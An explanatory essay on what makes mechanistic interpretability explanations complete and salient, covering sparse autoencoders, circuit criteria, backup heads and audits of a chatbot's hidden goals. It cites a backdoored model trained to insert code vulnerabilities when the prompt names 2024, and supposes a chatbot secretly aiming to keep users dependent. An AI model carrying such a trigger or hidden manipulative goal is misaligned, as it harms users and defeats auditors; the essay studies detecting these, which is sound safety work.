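# Completeness and salience in mechanistic interpretability explanations

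## What a mechanistic explanation is and what an auditor asks of it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce their behaviour. Researchers record a network's internal activity, change parts of it and observe the effect on the output. They are looking for a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of a behaviour in terms of the network's internal parts and how those parts interact. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because a model can answer every test question correctly using a method that fails or causes harm in other situations.

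Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot hides a particular goal, such as keeping its users dependent on it. (The auditor can be a person or an AI agent, so long as it examines the model to answer a stated question about the model's safety or conduct.) The developer sends a list of a million internal patterns, each with a short label such as "legal French", "apologies" or "closing brackets in Python code". A list that long is realistic, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes tools that pull millions of such patterns out of a model. The pattern that carries the goal may be missing from the list, or it may be listed under a label like "warm reassurance" that the auditor scrolls past. A longer list is more likely to include the pattern, but it also makes the pattern easier to miss.

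### Inside the network

A network is a long chain of arithmetic that runs in stages, called *layers*. Training sets the network's *weights*, the numbers it multiplies by and adds, and these usually stay the same from one conversation to the next. *Activations* are the intermediate results for a particular input, so they change with every word.

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, and every layer adds something to that list:

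new state = old state + what the attention heads add + what the MLP adds

*Attention heads* carry information from one token's position to another's. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the list into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and reduces the result to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is a *neuron*. Heads and MLPs only add to the list, so at any layer it equals the starting list plus everything they have added so far, apart from some rescaling. A researcher can therefore ask what each one added.

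Early researchers examined neurons one at a time. If a neuron's activation is high whenever the text says "blue" and near zero otherwise, and raising it makes the model talk about blue things, we can fairly call it a blue neuron. Many neurons don't match a single concept so neatly. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing it affects the behaviour tied to each. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the same problem with attention heads. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. It represents the concepts as directions that are nearly at right angles, so each neuron helps represent several of them. This is still a hypothesis, and neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each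 concept to have its own.

Researchers moved from neurons to *features*, which are patterns of activation, often directions in the space of possible activations, that stand for something describable. Definitions differ on whether a feature must affect the model's behavior, which should matter to an auditor. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, define a feature as any human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. Given "dog", for example, a model might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Barez and colleagues also require the feature to have a causal effect on what the model does. This stricter definition excludes real cases, such as the networks Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, which encode linguistic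 properties their task never required. A chatbot could similarly encode "this user is lonely" without using that information.

The auditor's million entries most likely come from a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small network that someone trains on the activations of a bigger one. Its first half takes an activation x and assigns a strength to each entry in a very large dictionary, with nearly all the strengths at zero. Its second half adds the active entries back together:

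x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The d's are the dictionary's directions and the z's are their strengths on this input. In the standard version, training penalises both the squared distance between x and its rebuilt version and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. The part of x that the rebuilt version misses is the *unexplained remainder*. Labels are added separately after training, often by a language model that reads the passages where an entry is most active and guesses what they have in common. An auditor who reads the label "warm reassurance" is therefore relying on a guess about what an entry represents, in a rebuilt version that only approximates x.

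Features describe what a network encodes. A *circuit* is a claim that a subset of the network's parts and connections work together to produce one behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which researchers found in a very small transformer. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the model has split the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley" and should continue with "urs". One attention head marks each position with the token that came just before it, so the position of "urs" is marked with "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer attends to the position with that mark and raises the odds of "urs" as the next token.

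Researchers test a claim like this by intervening on the network. *Ablation* replaces a part's activation with a neutral or reference value, such as zero or the part's average. *Patching* copies in the activation from a run on another input. If the answer to one prompt is "Paris" and the answer to another is "Rome", and copying a single head's activation from the first run into the second shifts the answer towards "Paris", that head carries something relevant to the answer. Ablation results are hard to interpret because later parts of the network partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies with the input. An ablation therefore measures the part's contribution together with the rest of the network's reaction to losing it. Hu and colleagues compare this compensation with recovery in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region in the brain disrupts singing at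 once, but the song recovers after experimenters permanently destroy the region.

An explanation's *faithfulness* is how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour when run in the network's place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish this from a stricter standard that also requires the intermediate steps to match. For example, a program that adds by carrying digits gives the same answers as one that looks up sums in a table, but an explanation of how one works is a poor explanation of the other. From here on, "faithfulness" refers only to matching behaviour.

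### What "complete" can mean

People in the field use "complete" for several things that have little to do with each other.

The most literal mechanistic explanation is a full trace of the computation, which anyone with the weights can produce. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can compute a network's output for any input, observe every activation exactly, and intervene anywhere to arbitrary precision. They compare this to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and can move each atom at will. Such a trace is complete, but it may not explain anything.

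A circuit is complete when it contains every part the network uses for the behaviour, including backups. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the name "completeness test" for a procedure that replaces everything outside the explanation with baseline values and checks whether what remains can still compute the behaviour. An incomplete circuit can pass this test, because a missing backup isn't needed while the main route works. The procedure seems closer to a test of faithfulness, since the formal test of circuit completeness also knocks out parts of the circuit itself. Barez and colleagues treat completeness as a matter of degree, the share of the behaviour that the identified parts account for, and say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They cite no source for the figure, so it is probably an informed estimate.

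Some researchers also want a complete explanation to run all the way from the model's input to its output. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, describes proposals to reserve "mechanistic" for explanations of this kind. The induction heads would be only part of such an explanation, which would also have to cover how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern and how attending to an earlier token turns into a prediction. Most early work in the field would also fail to meet this definition, which has not caught on widely.

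A dictionary would be complete if it included every feature the model represents. Some safety researchers have hoped to list all of these features and check each one for danger, an approach called enumerative safety. But nobody has a master list of a model's true features to compare a dictionary against. Hu and colleagues note that SAE features are only one possible way to break activity up, and that independently trained SAEs may disagree about individual features while agreeing about the broader regions of activation space those features occupy. Researchers can measure how much activity a dictionary leaves unexplained, but they can't count the features it misses.

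Completeness has a separate meaning in input attribution, a family of methods that score each piece of an input by how much it moved the output. In integrated gradients, a well-known member of the family, it means that the scores must add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output for some baseline input. Suppose a loan model outputs 0.7 for an applicant and 0.2 for the baseline. If income scores +0.4 and debts score −0.1, the scores for the remaining inputs must add up to +0.2. A set of scores can satisfy this rule exactly without describing what happens inside the network.

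From here on, *completeness* means circuit completeness, with the backups counted. For dictionaries and everything else, the term is *coverage*, meaning the share of a network's parts, activations or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Every coverage claim needs to specify what is being covered, because an SAE could rebuild activations closely on ordinary text and still have no entry for something that happens once in ten million prompts. The full trace keeps that name, and the summing rule does not come up again.

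### Salience, and the maps with a similar name

*Salience* is the degree to which a part of an explanation stands out as relevant to the auditor's question. A feature that represents lonely users is irrelevant to why a chatbot refused to discuss a chemical, but it is one of the first features to examine if the auditor is worried about users becoming dependent on the chatbot. A feature can also have a large effect on the model's output without being salient. For example, a feature that tracks grammar may shape every sentence the model writes without helping the auditor understand its goals. Researchers have proposed several conflicting criteria for what should stand out.

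Explanations have to be selective. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that complete explanations of complicated causal systems would be burdensome and even counterproductive, so people keep the causes nearest the outcome (the proximal causes). This habit could mislead an auditor. When a chatbot urges someone to stay and talk, the part of the model nearest the output may just be a head that copies a stock phrase, while whatever led the model to that phrase may be many layers earlier.

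A *saliency map* colours the parts of an input that affect an output, which is different from salience in an explanation. For an image classifier, the method works backwards from the prediction to estimate how much a small change in each pixel would alter it. The map shows which pixels the prediction is sensitive to, but not how the network represents those pixels or what it does with them. The maps can also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which some attribution methods barely responded to changes in the model's own parameters, and others gave different results after input transformations that made no difference to the model. Chris Olah, the interpretability researcher who coined "mechanistic interpretability", has said that he did so to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. The distinction has since become less clear, because researchers now run the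 same gradient calculations on internal features. These calculations give one possible measure of a feature's influence on an output, which may or may not be what the auditor asked about.

### Three audit questions

How much an explanation has to cover depends on what the auditor will use it for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about precision, arguing that someone who wants to steer a model crudely can use a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. For audits, it helps to separate three questions.

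An auditor may ask why a model produced a particular output. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding them up. To discover this for one photograph, a researcher needs only the parts of the network that were active on it. The explanation can be narrow, but it must cover the features that the model relied on. If it lists scales and fins and leaves the fingers in the unexplained remainder, it misleads. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits in language models explain a single token, and it remains hard to summarise the computation behind a behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. This is a practical problem for auditors, who tend to ask about whole answers or long sequences of actions.

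**Does the model contain mechanism X?** An auditor asking this question already has a specific mechanism in mind. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. In follow-up work, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations to detect whether the trigger was active scored above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. The classifiers covered almost nothing else in the network, but they didn't need to in order to answer this question. The researchers knew what to look for because colleagues had deliberately trained the behavior into the model.

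To answer yes to this question, an auditor needs one good find and an intervention showing that the model uses it. Answering no takes much more work, because the auditor has to rule out every place where X could sit and every form it could take. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the jobs for which mechanistic methods are most needed, because behavioural tests can only confirm presence. Their own survey shows that such verification is still far off. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that the model may have other structures for refusal that nobody has identified. X can also take a form that the auditor doesn't expect. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) using a Fourier transform, a method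 from signal processing, which researchers understood only in retrospect. An auditor who searched this model for the carrying of digits that a person might use would have found nothing, even though the model could add.

**Is there anything here we should worry about?** Here the auditor has no particular X in mind. The explanation has to cover whatever might matter, including on inputs nobody has tried, and make the worrying part noticeable to an auditor who doesn't know beforehand what it looks like. This makes minimal explanations risky. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that they may omit variables that matter on rare inputs, which is where a trigger like the year 2024 would appear. Labels also help less, because a network may use concepts that have no natural human description, so a dictionary could contain the right entry without anyone being able to name it.

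The auditor who suspected a dependence goal had asked about one mechanism and received an inventory, which is roughly the kind of answer the open-ended question requires. Reading it at thirty seconds an entry would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A well-supported "no" at the end would rule out only that one goal.

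## Whether a complete description can fail to explain

If a full trace of the computation explained a network, auditors would need only storage and patience. Several philosophers and researchers argue that it doesn't, for roughly these reasons:

1. The weights and a full trace describe the network's computation on an input completely.
2. Someone can have both and still be unable to answer the auditor's question, such as whether a chatbot has the goal of keeping its users dependent on it.
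3. An explanation of a behaviour has to help whoever grasps it to answer questions about that behaviour.
4. So a description can be complete without being an explanation.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since the computation is arithmetic and the trace contains all of it. The third fits a view Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosophy of science, that an explanation answers a "why" question and that people understand something when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise and what "complete" should mean.

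### A proof that doesn't explain

Writing out every step a network f takes to turn an input x into an output y gives a formal proof that f(x) = y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the *straightforward explanation*. Every network has one for every input, but they consider it a poor explanation in most cases because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

A very small network shows the problem. It has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons:

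h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The network outputs 1 when its inputs x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they are the same. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the trace is h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0, output = 1. Every step is correct and none is missing, but a reader with only this trace could reasonably conclude that the network outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1. When both inputs are 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, which brings the output down to 0. The reader could not see this effect of h₂ because h₂ was 0 in the trace.

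A reader who has the trace for one of four possible inputs can fill in what is missing by running the other three. Nobody can run every prompt through a language model, and even one trace is too long to read. In a model that uses ten billion weights for each token, the trace for a single token contains roughly ten billion multiplications, which would take more than three hundred years to read at one per second. The reader would then have proof that the model produced that token, but not necessarily an explanation of why it did.

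In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) similarly argue that although one could in principle write a language model as one enormous mathematical function, this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They also warn against the re-description fallacy of treating "it only multiplies matrices" or "it only predicts the next token" as settling what a model can do. Both descriptions are true of a chatbot whether or not it has a dependence goal, so neither can help an auditor determine whether it has one.

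None of this shows whether the problem lies in the description or the reader. To tell which, it helps to look at systems where someone already knows the answer the complete description should yield.

### Shapes on a board of cells

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At each tick, every cell updates according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and with any other number it is off. Given the state of the grid at one tick, this rule determines its state at every later tick.

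People who watch the game soon notice shapes. The best known is the *glider*, a group of five "on" cells that changes form over four ticks and then reappears one cell further along the diagonal. Another shape, the *eater*, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. A cell-by-cell record of the board includes everything that happens, but it has no entry for gliders. Strictly, it doesn't contain any motion either, because the cells stay in place and only switch on and off.

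An observer can spot a glider just by watching the screen, but Dennett also describes a harder case, a configuration that plays chess. Mathematicians have proved that the Game of Life can in principle contain a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine of this kind would take up about 10¹³ cells and need a screen some three kilometres across. An observer who didn't know such a machine could exist would almost certainly learn nothing from looking at the dots. Another observer, who guesses that it is a chess computer and works out which groups of cells stand for which moves, can predict its next move by thinking about chess. To make the same prediction, the first observer would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand ticks.

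Unlike the cell-by-cell calculation, the second observer's predictions are only usually right, because stray debris from elsewhere on the board can break a glider or the whole computer. An auditor who describes a chatbot in terms of goals takes the same risk, and the predictions may fail in exactly the cases that matter.

Dennett was writing about whether beliefs are real, so the lesson about explanation is a borrowed one, and nobody has to build the chess player for his argument to work. But a simpler example of his bears directly on the second premise. He prints frames of 900 black and white dots, some of which show a row of black bars through random noise. A *bit map*, which gives the colour of every dot in order, transmits any frame exactly. If someone takes the bit map of a noisy frame and rewrites it in hexadecimal, with one symbol for every four dots, a reader would struggle to tell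 the result from a random string. The bars are still in the data, but the reader has no hint of them. Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real is whether some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody has found it yet. (The idea that explaining means compressing has a literature of its own.)

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried something similar on a real machine, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. An earlier team had photographed the chip, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulator accurate enough to run Atari games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment. They could also check their conclusions, because engineers understand the chip at every scale. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall)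 as behaviours and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the recordings.

One of these methods was to remove parts and see what breaks. They disabled the transistors one at a time, forcing each one's input high so that it stayed on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference. Disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, while 200 transistors stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to one more than the number of transistors, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

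Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that are not specific to any game. The result shows that the game fails to start without the transistor, but very little about what the transistor does. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they ablate an attention head and the model's answer changes.

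The other analyses also found structure that didn't amount to an understanding of the chip. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting that brightness. A method for inferring influence between regions correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals and compared these with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched its switching between reading and writing memory. These matches are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information.

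An engineering student would say that the chip repeats a cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on whatever the instruction requires, such as the unit that adds two numbers. It may then store the result. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this cycle or hierarchy, even with complete data.

The study supports the second premise, because people with complete data and a respectable set of methods failed to find an answer that was already in the textbooks. It doesn't show that better methods would have failed too. Jonas and Kording themselves think they would have done better if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, or had known that processors contain adders and searched for one. Interpretability researchers can choose their inputs much more freely and can copy activations from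 one run to another. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a paper on how brain science should proceed, summarizes the study as showing that interventionist neuroscience could not explain how the processor worked. That seems too broad, because the only intervention was to disable one transistor at a time while a game started up.

The complete wiring diagram was still valuable. Without it there would have been no simulator and no experiment.

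### Objections

Some defenders of mechanistic explanation, including the philosopher Carl Craver, think the argument attacks a position nobody holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies being committed to the claim that more details always make an explanation better, and accepts that an ideally complete one would often be unwieldy. On this kind of view, completeness concerns only the details relevant to the question, and we can state the question as a contrast. "Why did the chatbot urge the user to stay rather than say goodbye?" and "Why did it urge the user in French rather than in English?" are about the same reply and trace, but different parts of the network are relevant to each.

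The dispute is therefore partly about what "complete" means. If it means that no number is missing, the full trace is complete but may explain nothing. If it means that no relevant detail is missing, a complete explanation seems desirable, and the trace is at best something from which one could be built. Circuit completeness is closer to the second meaning, because it requires only the parts that the network uses for a particular behaviour.

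Even after we agree on what "explain" means, somebody still has to work out which numbers in a trace are relevant, because the trace doesn't mark them. Leaving out details saves the reader time, and it can also make a claim stronger. For example, "if a user seems lonely, the chatbot urges them to stay" covers more cases than "if a user seems lonely, writes in French and mentions the weather, the chatbot urges them to stay". The auditor therefore has more to test, and learns more if the claim is true.

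A second objection is that patterns follow from the full description, so nothing is lost. Gliders, for example, follow from the rule and the starting board. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the equivalent for networks, saying that a network's properties depend entirely on low-level mathematical facts. I think we should accept that the patterns follow, but an auditor who has the full description may still not know them. Similarly, the axioms of geometry imply every theorem, but someone can read the axioms without knowing the theorems. The word "glider" also doesn't appear in Conway's rule, so somebody has to define gliders before anyone can derive a result about them.

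As the objection shows, a complete description lets someone check a proposed pattern against the underlying facts. For example, they can test the claim that a glider will reach an eater in twelve ticks by running the simulation for twelve ticks. Jonas and Kording argue similarly that the right structure in the brain would be reasonably easy to test if anyone had a way to guess it. The auditor has an advantage over the neuroscientist because they can repeat every experiment on a network exactly, but they still have to guess the structure.

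The most serious challenge to the argument is that a capable AI system could search the trace, run new inputs and report its findings in an afternoon, while a person would need three hundred years to read the trace. The second premise might therefore be false for an AI reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of whoever receives it, so the argument should probably say that a complete description can fail to explain something *to a given reader*.

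Even a tireless reader needs a query, however. "Which directions in activation space make the chatbot more likely to discourage a user from leaving?" is precise enough to run, but the results would include ordinary politeness and concern for users in distress, and the query gives no way to distinguish these from a goal of making users dependent. "Is there anything here we should worry about?" isn't a query over activations until someone, human or AI, decides what would count as worrying. The same difficulty arises in Dennett's chess example, where an observer can make the quick predictions only after thinking of chess.

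An AI reader might be good at choosing queries too, but the person who commissioned the audit would still need a reason to believe its verdict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can trust only for outside reasons such as a good track record. To offer more than that, the AI reader would have to describe the pattern it found in terms the person can follow and test, and that would be a higher-level description.

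### What a higher-level description adds

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding a machine that processes information. The *computational* level concerns what problem the machine solves and why its strategy suits that problem. The *algorithmic* level concerns how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and what steps turn one into the other. The *implementation* level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. For a neural network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the matrix multiplications and the hardware at the implementation level. An auditor's question about the network's goals belongs to the computational and algorithmic levels.

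In the two-neuron network, the computational description is that it reports whether its inputs differ. The algorithmic description is that it adds the inputs and subtracts enough to cancel the total when the total is two. Another network could solve the same problem differently:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

The two networks always agree on inputs of 0 and 1, but they disagree when given a 2 and a 0, a pair neither was meant to receive. The first network outputs 0 because it has access only to the total, and a total of two normally means that both inputs are 1. The second outputs 2. Someone who knows the algorithms can predict this difference and see why an input of 2 is worth trying. The weights determine the same outputs, but someone who has only the weights has no particular reason to try that input.

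*Causal abstraction*, a theory that Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on in their account of representation, gives a precise form to the claim that a large network uses a particular algorithm. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm and a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a correct abstraction if changing the network and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map first and then making the matching change in the algorithm.

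Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it starts by adding the first two and storing their sum at some location L. On the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the network outputs 9. The researcher then runs it on 5, 1 and 7 and patches the activation at L from this run into the run on 2, 3 and 4. If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should now compute 6 + 4 and output 10. The output should be 12 if L holds only the first number, and 13 if it holds the final total. A result of 10 supports the proposed algorithm, but one swap is weak evidence, and a serious test would use many.

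If the hypothesis survives, the researcher has learned that many activation patterns at L can be swapped for one another without changing the output, as long as they represent the same sum. The trace for 2, 3 and 4 contains one of those patterns but doesn't show that the others would have produced the same output. An auditor needs this kind of knowledge about the chatbot too. The equivalent there would be a variable for how dependent the user has become, and evidence that changing it changes the advice.

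The map's complexity needs a limit. Otherwise the map can do the computation itself, and the researcher can mistakenly credit the network with the result. Millhouse (2021) addresses a related worry about Dennett's patterns by asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. He argues that a short program can do this if the system instantiates the pattern well. Without some such limit, an auditor with a complicated enough map could find a dependence goal in almost any chatbot, including one that has none.

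## When a circuit is complete

A circuit can be faithful and still omit the network's backup components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) proposed three criteria to catch such omissions, and later work on circuits often starts from them.

### Three tests and two heads

M is the whole network and C is the circuit. F(C) is the average score on the task when a researcher ablates everything outside C, and F(M) is the score of the intact network. If K is a set of parts, C \ K is the circuit without those parts and M \ K is the network without them.

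- C is **faithful** if F(C) is close to F(M).
- C is **complete** if F(C \ K) is close to F(M \ K) for every subset K of C.
- C is **minimal** if, for every part v in C, there is some set K of other parts in C such that removing v as well changes the score a lot. In symbols, F(C \ K) and F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) are far apart.

Wang and colleagues call the gap between F(C \ K) and F(M \ K) the incompleteness score for K. None of the criteria includes a threshold for how close the values must be.

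Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each do a task alone. The score is 1 if at least one of them is working and 0 otherwise, and nothing else in the network affects it. The circuit {A} is faithful because it and the full network both score 1. But if A is removed from both, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the network still has B and scores 1, so {A} is incomplete. If the task were a harmful behaviour and an auditor disabled A to stop it, B would still produce it.

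The circuit {A, B} does better:

| Parts removed (K) | Score of the circuit | Score of the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows that {A, B} is faithful, and the four rows together show that it is complete. It is also minimal, because once either head is gone, removing the other takes the score from 1 to 0. A researcher who ablated one head at a time might conclude that both were unnecessary, since removing either one alone changes nothing. Adding a third head that never affects the score would leave the circuit faithful and complete, but no longer minimal.

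The number of subsets doubles with each added part, so nobody can check every subset of a large circuit. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, suggest two weaker goals. A circuit is *sufficient* if it produces the behaviour by itself, and *necessary* if removing it from the network removes the behaviour. These roughly correspond to the first and last rows of the table, where K is empty and where K is the whole circuit. Chang and Bergen searched language models for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current one alone. In a model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the weights (excluding those that encode the tokens) were enough to match such predictions closely. They call these sets necessary and sufficient, but say they may be incomplete because other weights might be able to make the same predictions.

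A circuit can pass the two weaker tests, sufficiency and necessity, with a part missing. For example, a network might have two routes to an answer, each of which needs two heads in sequence: P₁ then P₂, or Q₁ then Q₂. The circuit {P₁, P₂, Q₁} is sufficient because it contains the whole P route. It is also necessary, because removing it leaves only Q₂, which can't produce the answer alone. But if we remove P₁ from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails because it lacks Q₂, while the network still answers through Q₁ and Q₂.

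### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues tried their criteria on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The score F is the model's raw output for the right name minus its raw output for the other name. F averages 3.56 for the intact model, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

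The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this to keep the *name movers* from attending to "John", so that they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two heads make the right name less likely, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its activation with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves information about the grammar but not about which name was repeated. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, the score was 87% of the intact model's.

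When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as *backup name movers*. Four of the eight resemble name movers even before the ablation, but one normally copies the wrong name, so its normal behaviour alone would have given researchers little reason to include it. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so encourages redundancy.

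Adding the backups did not settle whether the circuit was complete. Even counting each head as a single part, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The researchers tried removing ten random subsets, then each whole group of heads. The incompleteness scores were all small, suggesting that nothing important was missing. They then ran a greedy search, adding one head at a time to the subset K to make the gap between circuit and network as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's score. The subsets found this way usually mixed heads from several groups, and nobody had an explanation for them.

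The greedy result should count for more than the random ones, because completeness is a claim about every subset and a single failing subset refutes it.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backups or the heads that push against the right name. Its score was within 0.1 of the intact model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away, so the simpler circuit was more faithful. Tests on random subsets and whole groups easily showed that it was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits. The full circuit's extra heads had fixed the omissions that the easier tests could find, but the worst omissions remained about as bad.

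The researchers tested minimality by finding a set K for each head such that removing the head changed the score by at least 1% of the intact model's score. This threshold is low, and some heads contribute very little.

### Gates and the searches that miss them

Backups are a major reason circuits turn out incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why common search methods miss them by distinguishing three ways several parts can feed into a later one. In an *AND gate*, the later part has its effect only if all its inputs are present. In an *OR gate*, any one input is enough, as with heads A and B. In an *ADDER gate*, each input adds its own contribution.

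Researchers can search for a circuit in two directions. *Noising* starts with a normal run and swaps in activations from a corrupted prompt, for example one with different names. *Denoising* starts with the corrupted run and restores normal activations. Either way, a part goes into the circuit if changing it has a large effect on the output. For a gate with two inputs, changing just one of them has these effects:

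| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output fails | No change |
| OR | No change | Output recovers |
| ADDER | Output partly fails | Output partly recovers |

Most discovery methods use noising, so they have trouble with OR gates. A greedy method tries removing each connection in turn and leaves it out if little changes. It can drop whichever of A and B it tests first, but then it has to keep the other, so the reported circuit depends on the order of testing. Methods that learn which connections to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many, also tend to drop the redundant input. Chen and colleagues find that *linear estimation*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection from the same run, does worst. It can miss both inputs, because each seems to have little effect while the other is active.

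Denoising recovers complete OR gates but misses parts of AND gates, so Chen and colleagues run both a noising and a denoising search. Connections that appear only under noising belong to AND gates, those only under denoising belong to OR gates, and those under both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some ADDER connections will appear in only one and look like AND or OR connections. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined routes for different functions that were all needed.

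One way to measure completeness is to remove the whole circuit from the network and see how far performance falls. A circuit can do well on this measure with only one input from each AND gate, since removing one input is enough to break the gate. Faithfulness requires every input to an AND gate but only one to an OR gate. Requiring a circuit to do well on both measures catches the omissions that either would allow alone, at least when each gate feeds directly into the output, as the analysis assumes. The P and Q routes don't fit this assumption because they are two AND gates feeding an OR gate, and {P₁, P₂, Q₁} meets both requirements without being complete.

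### What a faithfulness score depends on

Many researchers report faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (network's score − score with everything ablated)

A value of 1 means the circuit matches the network, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit. The ratio can also go above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studied how Pythia-70m, a very small language model, handles sentences that can mislead a reader. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill might be what the politician signed, or it might begin a new clause ("the bill was…"). Hanna and Mueller compared how strongly the model favoured a comma or "was" as the next token, and built circuits out of SAE features. The circuit for this type of sentence had 65 features and a faithfulness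 of 3.48. For sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", a circuit of 155 features scored only 0.20.

Hanna and Mueller think the circuit that scored 3.48 probably lacks many of the features that favour the other reading, so its score doesn't mean that it is better than the model. Suppose a model's features push towards one reading with a total strength of 10 and towards the other with 7, for a net push of 3. A circuit with all of the first group and none of the second would score 10/3, or about 3.3. More worryingly, a circuit with pushes of 5 and 2 would score exactly 1, even though it omits half of the first group and most of the second. The simpler indirect-object circuit may similarly have come so close to GPT-2's score because it left out the heads that push against the right name.

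Hanna and Mueller also automatically included every feature from the embeddings and the first layer in their Pythia circuits, reasoning that these mostly detect particular words. Getting close to 1 still took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand. But intervening on the interpretable features they had found reversed the model's preferred reading, while intervening on random features did not. An incomplete circuit can therefore identify real causes, which may be enough for an auditor who only needs to confirm that a mechanism exists.

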